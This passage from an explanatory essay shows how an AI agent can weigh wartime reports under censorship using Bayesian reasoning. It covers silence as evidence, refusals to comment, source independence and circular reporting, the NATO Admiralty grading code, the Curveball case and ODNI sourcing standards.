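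In principle the agent can undo the distortion by dividing each count by its coverage. In the example with 200 missiles, 80 reports at a coverage of 0.8 imply 100 damaged homes, and five reports at 0.05 imply 100 damaged bases. But if the agent guessed 0.02 for bases, it would get 250, and if it guessed 0.1, it would get 50. When the censor lets nothing through, as in Israel in 2025, there is no count to correct. The agent can say that it doesn't know how many missiles hit bases, but it can't work out the number from the number of damaged homes.

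A selected sample can mislead even if everything in it is genuine. In 2026, American satellite firms withheld their images while Iranian state-affiliated agencies published their own, which showed damage to American bases. *Washington Post* reporters checked 128 of the Iranian images (analysis also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*, 2026). They verified 109 against European and commercial satellite images, set aside 19 as inconclusive, and found no sign of manipulation in any. In all, they counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites, far more than the U.S. government had acknowledged.

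Iranian outlets were a good source on whether a particular American hangar was damaged, but a worse one on how accurate Iran's strikes were. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the Iranian images, saw no random craters and concluded that the attacks were precise. The images would probably have shown any craters beside the damaged buildings. But the outlets chose what to release, and they had little reason to publish a picture of a missile that had missed the base altogether.

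New reporting restrictions can also look like changes in the war. Wishart (2026) reports in *Journalists face restrictions, detention covering Mideast war* that footage of interceptions made up much of the early coverage from Israel until the army banned it. An agent that estimated interceptions by counting these videos would have seen its estimate collapse after the ban. In Dubai, police prohibited any content that "contradicts official announcements", so the absence of public dispute does not make an official denial there more credible.

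### When the silence ends

Coverage can rise over time. Suppose coverage of the power station is 0.1 on the first day of a blackout and 0.15 after a month, because a few refugees have crossed the border and talked to reporters. It rises to 0.5 when the internet returns, and to 0.8 once analysts have checked satellite images of the area. If there is still no report of a hit, belief that one happened should be about 38% on the first day, 37% after a month, 25% when the internet returns, and 12% after the satellite analysis.

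Each of those figures starts from the original 40% and uses the coverage up to that date. It would be a mistake to apply the first day's ratio of 0.92 again for each day of silence, because the same blackout causes the silence every day, so the days are not separate chances to hear a report. After thirty days, that mistake would lower belief to about 5%, even though hardly anyone had been able to report anything.

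Planet Labs' archive shows how abruptly coverage can rise. The satellites kept photographing Iran while the company withheld the images, and software displayed notices in their place saying the data was unavailable, according to SatNews. An agent should treat such a notice very differently from a search that returns nothing, because the notice gives the reason for the gap. When Planet reopened the archive in July, the images documented damage at almost 800 Iranian military sites, Кенер reported for the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva. *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026), published by the outlet's English edition, Israel National News, called them one of the clearest assessments yet. An agent could have learned very little in May from the lack of published pictures of a damaged drone factory near Isfahan, but more by September, after the archive had reopened.

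It still couldn't have learned everything, because somebody first had to open the right image out of about 250,000, recognise the damage and publish the finding. Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's condition that evidence has to spread beyond whoever first holds it before its absence means anything. Analysts probably looked at missile bases before they looked at provincial power stations.

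Restrictions made for one war can limit information about another. Planet's restrictions on satellite images also applied to Gaza and southern Lebanon, where such images help people assess civilian damage, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). An agent asked about a Lebanese village should therefore check whether restrictions aimed at Iran also reduced the images available there.

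### Whether a ban is evidence

The ban is evidence of a hit only if the government was more likely to impose it after a real hit than without one. Otherwise, it only explains why nobody is reporting, though people often infer that a government that forbids filming may have something to hide.

A blanket ban is almost equally likely whether or not a particular site was hit, so its likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. The Israeli censor's directive of 1 March covered every security site in the country. It would have applied to a given air base whether or not a missile struck it three weeks later, so it can't be evidence of a strike there. A nationwide ban may suggest that a government expects damage somewhere, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular building was hit.

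A targeted restriction can be informative. Suppose police close the road to one power station on the morning after the reported strike and leave the roads to the others open. If they would do this with probability 0.6 after a hit and 0.2 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an agent that thought a hit 40% likely should now think it 67% likely. But police also close roads for unexploded drones and visiting ministers. If the probability of a closure without a hit should be 0.4, the agent's estimate rises only to 50%.

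*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2014) models what citizens should infer from silence when they know their ruler censors bad news. In the model, the press sometimes uncovers news about the regime, and the ruler can pay to suppress it. The ruler suppresses any news worse than a certain threshold. When citizens hear nothing, they therefore think somewhat worse of the regime, because good news would have been published.

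A simplified version with numbers shows why. Suppose news is equally likely to be good or bad, the press discovers it 80% of the time, and the ruler suppresses all bad news and no good news. Bad news then always leads to silence, while good news does so only the 20% of the time that the press misses it. After silence, the probability that the news was bad is 1 / 1.2, or 83%. If the press discovers only 20% of news, silence is common even when the news is good, and the probability is 56%. If the ruler suppresses all good news too, the probability stays at 50%.

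Shadmehr and Bernhardt find that a ruler would gain by committing to censor slightly less, because people would then interpret silence more favorably to him. *A dynamic model of censorship* (2024) similarly finds that if no news comes out about someone who can hide bad news about herself, she may lose her position sooner than if she could not hide it.

These results depend on good news being reported, but an army may keep quiet about a base that a missile missed, because that news would help the enemy too. Some governments, though, like to show that they are unharmed. Suppose this one would broadcast pictures of the intact station after half of all false claims of a hit, and never after a real hit. If no such pictures appear, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and belief in the hit rises from 40% to 57%. Before using such a figure, an agent needs evidence that the government does this,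 such as earlier broadcasts from other sites after false claims.

### Refusing to comment

People often find it suspicious when one particular source refuses to comment. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) explains this by supposing that the source wants its audience to believe something but is reluctant to lie. Such a source will speak if the truth suits it and may otherwise say nothing, so its silence suggests that what it would like to say is false. The inference is stronger when the source would know the truth and when lying would have serious consequences for it.

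In one experiment, 325 British participants read about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. When the question was whether the reform had made the country richer, participants thought it probably hadn't. When the question was whether it had made the country's debt worse, they thought it probably had. They drew stronger conclusions if the politician was the finance minister, or if he was in a parliament where lying was illegal. The model predicted the average answers very closely. In another experiment, about a colleague who wouldn't say whether a co-worker had misbehaved, its predictions were less accurate when the colleague was the co-worker's enemy. Both experiments measured what people infer from silence, so they don't show how often those inferences would be correct.

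Young and colleagues also make an exception for a source that has a genuine outside reason not to speak, such as a court case, and armies nearly always have such a reason. When *The Telegraph* asked the Israeli military about the five bases, it declined to comment on the hits and said only that "all relevant units maintained functional continuity", according to JNS's *Iranian missiles said to have hit five IDF bases during war* (2025). US Central Command declined to address a detailed summary of the *Washington Post*'s findings. A spokesperson disputed experts' claims that the damage was extensive but wouldn't give specifics.

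How strongly these refusals support a claim depends on how the same office responds to false ones. Suppose an agent thinks a reported hit is 40% likely to be real. If the military refuses to comment on 95% of real hits and 90% of false reports, its refusal raises that probability to only 41%. If it usually denies false reports within hours, and refuses to comment on only 30% of them but on 80% of real hits, the probability rises to 64%. An agent could look up how the office responded to earlier claims that turned out to be false. Without such a record, it should treat "no comment" as almost no evidence.

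### Whether this excuses conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theorists also say that the evidence is missing because somebody suppressed it. A reader could fairly ask why an agent that accepts this excuse for the power station shouldn't accept it for every other claim.

The agent doesn't treat censorship as evidence that a claim is true. In the blackout example, belief fell from 40% to 38%. Even if coverage were zero, so that a real hit could never become known, the ratio would be 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, and belief would rise only to 40.5%. Someone who thought a claim had a 1% chance of being true before the blackout should still think so afterwards. Young and colleagues discuss Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it was there, so the lack of evidence gives us no reason to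 change our minds, and we go on disbelieving in it because it was so improbable to begin with.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, take a similar view of arguments from missing evidence in general. They hold that the textbook fallacies are weak arguments with a legitimate form. An agent therefore doesn't need a separate rule for conspiracy theories, but it must be strict about the values it puts into the formula.

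Before an agent attributes silence to censorship, it needs evidence of the censorship that doesn't come from the claim itself. NetBlocks measured Iran's shutdown, and people can read the Israeli censor's directive. A secret order that nobody has seen is a further claim with its own low prior, and the agent has to multiply the two probabilities. The ban must also be able to hide the event. A blackout could hide a hole in a turbine hall but not the nuclear destruction of a city, which seismometers in other countries would record within minutes. If a city had been destroyed, the probability of coverage would be above 0.999, so silence would reduce a belief of 40% to less than 0.1%.

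The agent also mustn't count the same restriction twice. If it has already become more confident in a claim because police closed the road to the station, it can't become more confident again because no pictures have come from behind the roadblock. The roadblock would have stopped those pictures whether or not the claim was true.

Officials can misuse the excuse too. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, who answered critics of the Iraq war by saying that a lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction was not evidence that there were none. They think he was wrong to use the slogan in that case. When people have had a real chance to find something and haven't, that counts as evidence against its existence, whoever claims it exists.

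The drawback is that false claims survive a blackout as easily as true ones. A government can announce an enemy atrocity in a region it has cut off itself, and an agent may wait months for any evidence that could refute it. The agent's main protection is to give the announcement little weight from the start. Belief in a hit was only 14% after the attacking army's spokesman spoke, and a silent day under the blackout lowers it to about 13%.

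## When a second report counts as corroboration

The local reporter's claim raised belief in a hit on the power station from 10% to 40%. Suppose an equally careful visiting reporter now publishes the same claim. Her article might read the same either way, but belief should rise to 80% if she found out for herself and stay at 40% if she rewrote the local reporter's story.

### What independence means

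Corroboration is support from a second origin whose errors do not depend on those of the first. The usual formal definition is conditional independence. If C is the claim and R₁ and R₂ are the two reports, it requires that

P(R₂ | R₁, C) = P(R₂ | C)

P(R₂ | R₁, not C) = P(R₂ | not C)

Two reports about whether a missile hit a station are independent if, once you know whether it did, learning what one reporter wrote doesn't help you predict what the other wrote. So if there was no hit, one reporter's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. The definition assumes you know the truth because any two good reporters will tend to agree, since both report real hits.

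When both equations hold, the agent can multiply the likelihood ratios. The odds go from 1:9 to 36:9, which is a probability of 80%. Over a thousand nights, the two reporters would both report 81 of the 100 real hits, and both wrongly report a hit on about 20 of the other 900 nights. An outlet that copies everything the local reporter writes would repeat her claim whether it was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

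Many cases fall in between. Suppose a fire at the fuel depot next door sometimes fools the local reporter, and the visiting reporter can see the same fire. When the local reporter raises a false alarm, the visitor's chance of raising one too might be 0.5 instead of 0.15. The visitor's report then has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and belief rises to only 55%.

### Outlets, wording, origins and incentives

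People can mistake differences between reports for independence. Different outlets, for example, may all rely on one agency. Circular reporting occurs when information from one source arrives by several routes and appears to come from several sources, as happened with intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

Different wording doesn't prove that two reports are independent, since software can translate or rewrite a dispatch in seconds. Similar wording doesn't prove copying either, since two honest witnesses may describe an explosion in nearly the same words. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that, in general, the text of reports isn't enough to determine whether they are independent. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two sources that are each right 70% of the time both assert it. Belief should rise to 70% if one copied the other and to about 84.5% if they are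 independent. No rule based only on the reports' content can give the right answer in both cases.

Different origins are necessary for corroboration, but they aren't sufficient. Suppose two foreign news agencies each have a reporter in a capital at war. The information ministry takes both reporters to a damaged school but keeps them out of the next street, where there is a barracks. Each reporter saw the damage herself, so their reports corroborate each other about that. If both write that there was nothing military nearby, their reports don't corroborate each other on that point, because the censor caused both errors. Copying is only one reason why sources make the same error. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015), a paper about combining databases, mentions similar methods of collecting data as another.

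Sources with the same incentive can also tell the same lie without coordinating. Suppose the attacking army's spokesman and an exiled opposition party both want people to think the raid succeeded, and each one's claim that it did has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If those ratios already allow for the motive and the two didn't coordinate, their claims together raise belief from 10% to 20%. If the second report is instead an admission of the hit by the attacked country's energy ministry, with a likelihood ratio of 30, the two reports together raise belief to 83%.

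### What ten related sources are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors are partly related. They showed that a group of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If there are k sources and every pair has the same correlation, that smaller number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

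Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two sources, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula assumes that each source estimates a number, such as a death toll, and that the errors average zero, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have the same variance, a measure of spread. Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance of the error by k. When the errors are correlated, the shared part doesn't average out, so the variance falls only by the smaller factor in the formula.

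Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.8 independent sources (10 / 5.5). If each estimate of the deaths at the power station is typically wrong by 20, the average of ten independent estimates would be wrong by about 6. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be wrong by about 15, and adding more sources with the same correlation could not reduce the error below about 14.

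| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

In a war, an agent will rarely know ρ, the correlation between its sources' errors. But if it has reason to think ρ is at least 0.2, it should count ten sources as fewer than four independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler's formula is only approximate for yes-or-no claims. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for a model in which one source gives rise to three reports, each right 65% of the time. When all three agree, they are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.27 at 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, which are slightly too high.

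These figures also show that an agent loses some evidence if it counts every origin exactly once. If two journalists separately interview the nurse who counted the wounded, the second interview can reveal that the first journalist misheard her. But if the nurse miscounted, more interviews with her won't reveal the error.

### Agreement on an unlikely detail

Suppose both reporters also say that the missile struck the third of the station's ten transformers. If the hit was real and each would identify the right transformer 80% of the time, they would agree about 64% of the time. If both were mistaken about the hit and picked a transformer at random, they would agree 10% of the time. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 6.4, which raises belief in the hit from 80% to 96%.

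If they agreed only that the missile came at night, belief would stay at 80%. Nearly all missiles in this war might come at night, so two mistaken reporters would probably say that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who argued more generally in 1946 that a false witness's story is "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices" that false witnesses are unlikely to agree by chance.

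As a result, an agent should sometimes be more confident in a claim that was less plausible to begin with. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. For example, suppose a missile hit one of two power stations, and an agent asks a stranger which one. The stranger is equally likely to know the answer or to be guessing. The agent should be 75% confident in the answer, and 90% confident if a second such stranger independently agrees. With a hundred stations, the agent should be only about 50% confident in one stranger's answer, but 99% confident in two matching answers, because two guessers would hardly ever name the same station.

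When two reports conflict on a detail, each can still be evidence for its own version. McGrew, in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, considers two independent witnesses to a lottery with a hundred tickets, each of whom is right 75% of the time. If they name different tickets, each of those tickets has about a 43% chance of having won, and the other 98 together have about a 14% chance.

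A shared detail can also be a sign of copying. If two reports misspell the engineer's name the same way, one probably took it from the other, or both took it from a third. People may also make the same mistake independently. If everybody knows that the third transformer caught fire last month, two confused reporters might well both name it.

### The limits of a coherent story

If witnesses are conditionally independent and no single report changes how likely a claim is, all their reports together don't change it either, because each report has a likelihood ratio of one and the product of those ratios is also one. Some philosophers have thought that coherence, or how well the parts of an account fit together, could make a set of beliefs credible by itself. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that if enough independent witnesses agree, we should believe them even if none of them deserves any trust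 alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof against it in 2002.

Later results apply even to independent witnesses who each deserve some trust. Philosophers have proposed many measures of coherence that depend only on how probable the reported claims are, separately and in combination. Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that under any such measure, a more coherent set of reports can be less likely to be true, even when everything else is equal. They showed that for some pairs of sets, the reliability of the witnesses determines which is more likely to be true. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005, using only two witnesses who say the same thing.

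An earlier paper, Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, shows why coherence is hard to rank. In its example, police are looking for a body in Tokyo, using a map divided into 100 equal squares. One source says the body is in squares 41 to 60, and another says 51 to 70. In a second case, the two sources say 26 to 60 and 41 to 75. The second pair of reports overlaps by a larger proportion, but both reports are vaguer. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that neither pair is more coherent than the other.

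Critics object to the assumptions behind these proofs, particularly about what is held equal. Coherence is also still a useful clue. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. But an agent still has to find out where the reports came from, because a single press office can edit a false account until all its parts cohere.

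### What each kind of evidence can confirm

Suppose the claim is still that an American missile hit the power station and killed 30 workers. A second piece of evidence usually bears on only part of that claim.

| Second evidence | What it can confirm | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another eyewitness | An explosion, and roughly when and where | Whose missile it was and the full death toll |
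| A rival party's concession | Whatever that party would prefer to deny | Anything both sides want people to believe |
| Geolocated video | The place and the visible damage | Who fired, unless it shows the weapon |
| Satellite imagery | Damage visible from above, and the dates between which it appeared | Deaths, damage indoors and who fired |
| Sensor data, such as seismometer records | The time and rough location of a large blast | What exploded, why, and who died |

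McGrew uses an example to show how strongly an admission against interest can support a claim. A woman must announce the winner of a lottery with a hundred tickets, and her brother has threatened to harm her unless she names his ticket. The probability that the ticket she names won rises from 1% to about 8% if it is her brother's, and to about 83% if it is somebody else's. But a concession may cover only part of a claim. If Washington confirmed that one of its missiles hit the station but didn't mention casualties, the concession would establish who fired the missile but not that 30 workers died.

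To geolocate a video, an investigator matches what it shows to a known place. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) geolocates a video of the school in Minab. (The IRGC is Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.) The author first ran stills from the video through image search engines to check that nobody had posted it before the day of the strike, then compared the trees and buildings in it with satellite images. People shared another image as proof that a failed Iranian launch had hit the school, but it showed Zanjan, about 800 miles away. The snowcapped mountains in that image would not be visible from Minab.

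The article says that three people independently found the same coordinates for the school, which strengthens the finding. But it also says that a match someone had posted on Telegram greatly sped up the work, so that check may not have been fully independent. All three also examined the same video. Their agreement is good evidence of where someone filmed it, but the video didn't show who had fired. The article says that weapon fragments or footage of the impact could help answer that.

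Satellite and sensor data are useful for checking testimony because their errors usually have different causes from people's errors. Cloud can hide a crater, and a seismometer can record a quarry blast, but neither problem depends on a ministry's motives. The *Washington Post*, for example, checked Iranian state-affiliated images against European and commercial satellite pictures. The origin of the data still matters, because a satellite photograph that a ministry supplies has passed through an interested party.

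Strong evidence for one part of a claim may barely raise the probability of the whole claim. In the earlier estimates, the agent gave a hit a probability of 80% and the full claim 14%. A clear satellite image of a wrecked turbine hall could raise the probability of a hit to 99%, but the full claim would still be 18% likely.

### The two-source rule

Many newsrooms want two independent sources before they publish a sensitive claim as fact. The rule is easy to apply, and it makes reporters look for somebody who could prove them wrong, but it counts sources without weighing them. The spokesman and the exiled party satisfy it even though together they justify only 20% belief, while the energy ministry's concession justifies 77% on its own and doesn't satisfy it. Two careful, independent reporters raise belief in a claim from 10% to 80%, but from 1% to only 27%.

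One objection is that the rule delays true reports, and censorship makes this much worse. Of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, 400 were true. A second report would appear within a day for 360 of those with an open press, but for only 40 under the blackout. A newsroom that insisted on two sources would hold back the other 360 true claims during the blackout.

The claims that do pass would also be less reliable. If somebody else wrongly repeats 2% of the false claims, 12 false claims pass the rule in either case. With an open press, 97% of the claims that pass would be true, but under the blackout only 77% would be. The rule therefore gives less protection where people can't report freely, which is where an editor might most want to rely on it.

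Another objection is that two people repeating one rumour can satisfy the rule. A nurse and a shopkeeper may both tell a reporter that the station was hit because they read it in the same group chat. They have no reason to lie, but neither saw anything. The reporter can often discover this by asking each of them how they know. An agent reading published articles usually can't ask, so it has to look for phrases such as "residents said" and check whether the article indicates what those residents saw. If it doesn't, the agent should treat the second article as adding little.

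### How people count sources

People often fail to discount repeated information. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 Americans invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some participants read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and others read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. The two groups' average confidence that the economy would improve differed by only 2 points out of 100. People who read just one optimistic and one pessimistic article were 13 points less confident than those whose four optimistic articles cited the same expert.

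Participants were good at recalling which experts the articles had cited, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition. The effect was just as strong when students with no expertise had supposedly written the texts, so trust in four journalists not to all choose a bad expert seems unlikely to explain it. People did discount repetition when the claim was about something a witness could see directly, which is somewhat reassuring for reports of strikes. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, a newer study of 78 American adults, again found that most participants were equally persuaded whether or not a consensus was independent, though some found an independent one more persuasive.

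Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate a number from computer signals. In one task the four signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw those signals, while the other saw the 12 and then its average with each of the other three (10.5, 11 and 6). The second group could have worked out the original signals, and the instructions explained how the computers had combined them. Its median answer was still 9.1, compared with 8 in the first group.

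Most people either corrected for the repeated 12 almost completely or hardly at all. Tripling the payment didn't reduce the bias, but using only two signals essentially eliminated it. The bias also largely disappeared when the same people worked with both the original and the averaged signals, which drew their attention to the overlap. An agent that cites several articles with one origin should therefore point out the overlap to the user.

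## How intelligence services grade sources and state confidence

Intelligence officers often have a single report they can't check, and they have to describe it to somebody who will never see the original, such as a general deciding whether to move troops. Their services have written rules for this, many of which are public, and an AI agent could follow a good part of them. The rules have also failed badly at times, as when one informant's invented story helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

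### The Admiralty system

The British Admiralty's intelligence division developed the best-known grading code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. B2, for example, means that a usually reliable source has reported something that is probably true. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces the definitions that NATO issued in January 2003.

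| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: "tried and trusted" | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: it certainly came from a different source than what was already known |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in this case | 2 | Probably true: independence isn't certain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but it fits the target's known behaviour |
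| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: "unworthy of any confidence" | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or clashes sharply with known behaviour |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 mean that the officer can't judge the source's reliability or the information's accuracy, so they aren't the worst grades even though they come last. A new Telegram account gets an F because it has no track record, even if its owner is an honest nurse who lives opposite the power station. A source gets an E only after it has proved unreliable.

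NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a draft of a later manual on intelligence procedures, instructs officers not to let the letter and the number influence each other. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. The letter corresponds roughly to a likelihood ratio, and the number roughly to a prior plus any corroboration. The local reporter's carefulness justified a ratio of 6, which raised belief in a hit from 10% to 40%. If an officer gives her report a better number because she is careful, and a general who reads the grade then adjusts for her carefulness again, they have applied the 6 twice and belief rises to 80%.

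The draft manual also relabels grade 1 as "completely credible", removing the reference to other sources. The GlobalSpec catalogue lists NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) as inactive, so NATO may have changed the wording again since.

### Grading the power station report

Suppose an agent uses the 2003 definitions to grade the state agency's report that an American missile hit the power station and killed 30 workers. All twelve articles trace back to the agency, so the agent grades the agency once and ignores the outlets.

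The agency then needs a letter grade. If investigators later checked 20 of its earlier reports of strikes and found 13 correct, it would deserve some confidence and get a C. If only seven were correct, it would get a D. The agent should leave reports on unrelated subjects, such as football results, out of this count.

The number depends on which part of the report the agent is grading:

- **The hit.** Nobody else has reported it, which rules out a 1. Missiles have been hitting power stations all month, so the claim fits the pattern and gets a 3.
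- **The American missile.** If American forces have struck only military sites so far, this part tends to conflict with their known behaviour. It gets a 4.
- **The 30 deaths.** The agent doesn't know how many people work there at night and has nothing to compare the figure with. It gets a 6.

The results are C3, C4 and C6. If the local reporter publishes her own account of the hit the next day, and the agent is certain she didn't take it from the agency, the grade for the hit becomes C1. The other two grades don't change.

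The code's grade 1 has the same flaw as the two-source rule. Under the 2003 wording, a claim can count as "confirmed" as soon as it has a second origin, however poor that origin is.

The letter also reflects a source's history but not its reasons for making a particular claim. An energy ministry that has falsely denied hits for weeks would probably get a D, so if it suddenly admitted one, the report would be graded D3, while the careful local reporter's claim would be graded B3. An officer who sorted reports by grade would put the reporter's claim first, even though the ministry's admission is much stronger evidence.

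Grades 3 to 5 depend on whether a report fits what officers already think they know, which is a problem in a war full of surprises. The first true report of an American strike on a power station would get a 4 (doubtful). The Indian prince in Hume's essay on miracles, who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, would have given them a 5 (improbable).

### How consistently officers use the grades

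Researchers have been testing the code since the 1960s. In a 1975 study by Michael Samet, US Army captains read graded reports about pairs of camps and said which camp in each pair the enemy was more likely to attack. Later they gave a probability for every combination of letter and number. A captain who had chosen the camp with the A3 report over the one with the C1 report should have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the captains gave both grades the same probability or reversed the order. The great majority of captains were inconsistent in this way at least some of the time.

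Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that officers mostly give matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. Reliable sources mostly report things that are true, so matching grades would be common even if every officer judged the source and the information separately. Critics take the matches as a sign that officers don't do this, but the matches alone don't establish it. A 1978 study by Miron, Patten and Halpin is stronger evidence for their view, because it suggested that officers use a source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility and don't do the reverse.

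In a later experiment on how people interpret the grades, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated various combinations from 0 to 100. Two of the combinations paired conflicting grades: A5, where a reliable source reports something that looks improbable, and E1, where an unreliable source reports something that others confirm. The analysts rated E1 higher when asked how accurate the information was likely to be, but A5 higher when asked how trustworthy it was. When 175 members of the public did the same task, they also rated A5 as more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings for the two didn't differ significantly.

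It is less clear whether clashing grades make people inconsistent with themselves. Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts who rated the same grade twice were less consistent when the letter and number disagreed. But their measure of error tended to be smaller for extreme answers, which people give to A1 and E5. The pattern disappeared from their data with a different measure, and it didn't appear in the two newer samples either. Error was lowest for moderately mismatched grades, such as A3 and C1.

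An agent that told a user only that a claim was "C3" would leave the user to guess what the grade meant, and people trained to use the code disagree about that. The newer experiments are limited evidence of this disagreement because they showed people grades without any report attached, which isn't how analysts work. Only 62% of the 74 analysts said they were familiar with the two scales. Samet's captains did see plausible reports, and they gave more weight to the number than to the letter.

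### Curveball

A source's grade is worth little if nobody can check the source. In March 2005, the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that nearly everything American intelligence agencies thought they knew about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had built factories on trucks to produce biological agents. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports based on this single source between January 2000 and September 2001.

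The Germans wouldn't let American officers question Curveball, the Iraqi defector. Only one American official met him before the war, and came away with doubts. Analysts in Washington believed him largely because his account was detailed and technically plausible, but he was a chemical engineer and could have produced such an account whether or not the trucks he described existed.

Satellite images contradicted Curveball's story. They showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used to enter and leave the site. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. That was possible, but their only evidence for it was the conflict with Curveball's story. By treating the wall as a trick, they kept the images from counting against him.

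In October 2002 the agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had mobile production plants. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the plants to the UN Security Council and cited four human sources, one of whom was Curveball. The other three seemed to back him up, but the DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of those three was a fabricator and had failed to withdraw his report.

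A CIA division chief said that a German official had warned in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but George Tenet, then the CIA's director, said he had not heard of such a warning. The CIA did not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion, and it withdrew his reports two months later.

British intelligence had also received Curveball's story from the Germans. When Washington and London both spoke of mobile laboratories, much of their evidence came from him, though it could look as if two services had reached the same conclusion independently. NATO's draft manual warns of this kind of circular reporting and recommends an audit trail, so that an analyst can trace a report back to whoever collected it. Curveball's reports had such a trail, but it ended at the German service, which wouldn't let the Americans meet him.

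Lord Butler's inquiry in Britain concluded in July 2004 that the foreign service's reporting on Iraqi biological agents was seriously flawed. The British government then required every intelligence report to carry a source descriptor, a short account of where the information came from, according to *Coming Soon to GCHQ Reports* (2005), an article in SIDtoday, a leaked internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA began its own pilot the next year. It added four fields to each report, for the agency's access to the communication, the speaker, the source's reliability, and any further comment, according to a summary of The Intercept's *Pilot Effort Will Add 'Intelligence Source Descriptors' into NSA Reports* (2019).

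### What American analysts now have to write

Congress responded in 2004 with a law that called for checks on how agencies express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, turned this into two directives in 2007 and revised both in 2015. Directive 203 is *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ODNI approved again in June 2023, and Directive 206 is *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. An archived list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes both, with a notice that all such policies are under review.

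Directive 203 requires analysts to describe whatever affects the quality of a source, including its access to the information, its motives and possible bias, its expertise, the age of the information and the chance of deception. Such a description is much more useful than a letter from A to F. For the power station, a descriptor might read: "The state news agency of a country at war, which could have sent a reporter to the site and gains if foreign readers blame the United States." This shows why the agency deserves more trust about the explosion than about the missile.

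Analysts must also distinguish between information, which is what the source reported, assumptions, which the analyst takes for granted, and judgements, which are the analyst's conclusions. "The agency reports a hit" is information. "The agency would not invent an explosion that half the city could hear" is an assumption, and "a missile probably hit the station" is a judgement. If the district around the station turns out to have been evacuated, the assumption fails, and a reader who was told about it knows to trust the judgement less. ODNI wants analysts to explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong, and to name signs that would change their minds.

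In Directive 206, which covers sourcing, ODNI tells analysts to cite the most original usable source. It also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole that identifies which ones matter most to the main judgements and which really corroborate or contradict each other. If analysts had written such a summary for Curveball's reports, they would have had to state that the case for the laboratories rested mostly on one man whom American officers could not question. In a crisis, analysts can publish without the sourcing, but they have to reissue the product with its sources within 30 days.

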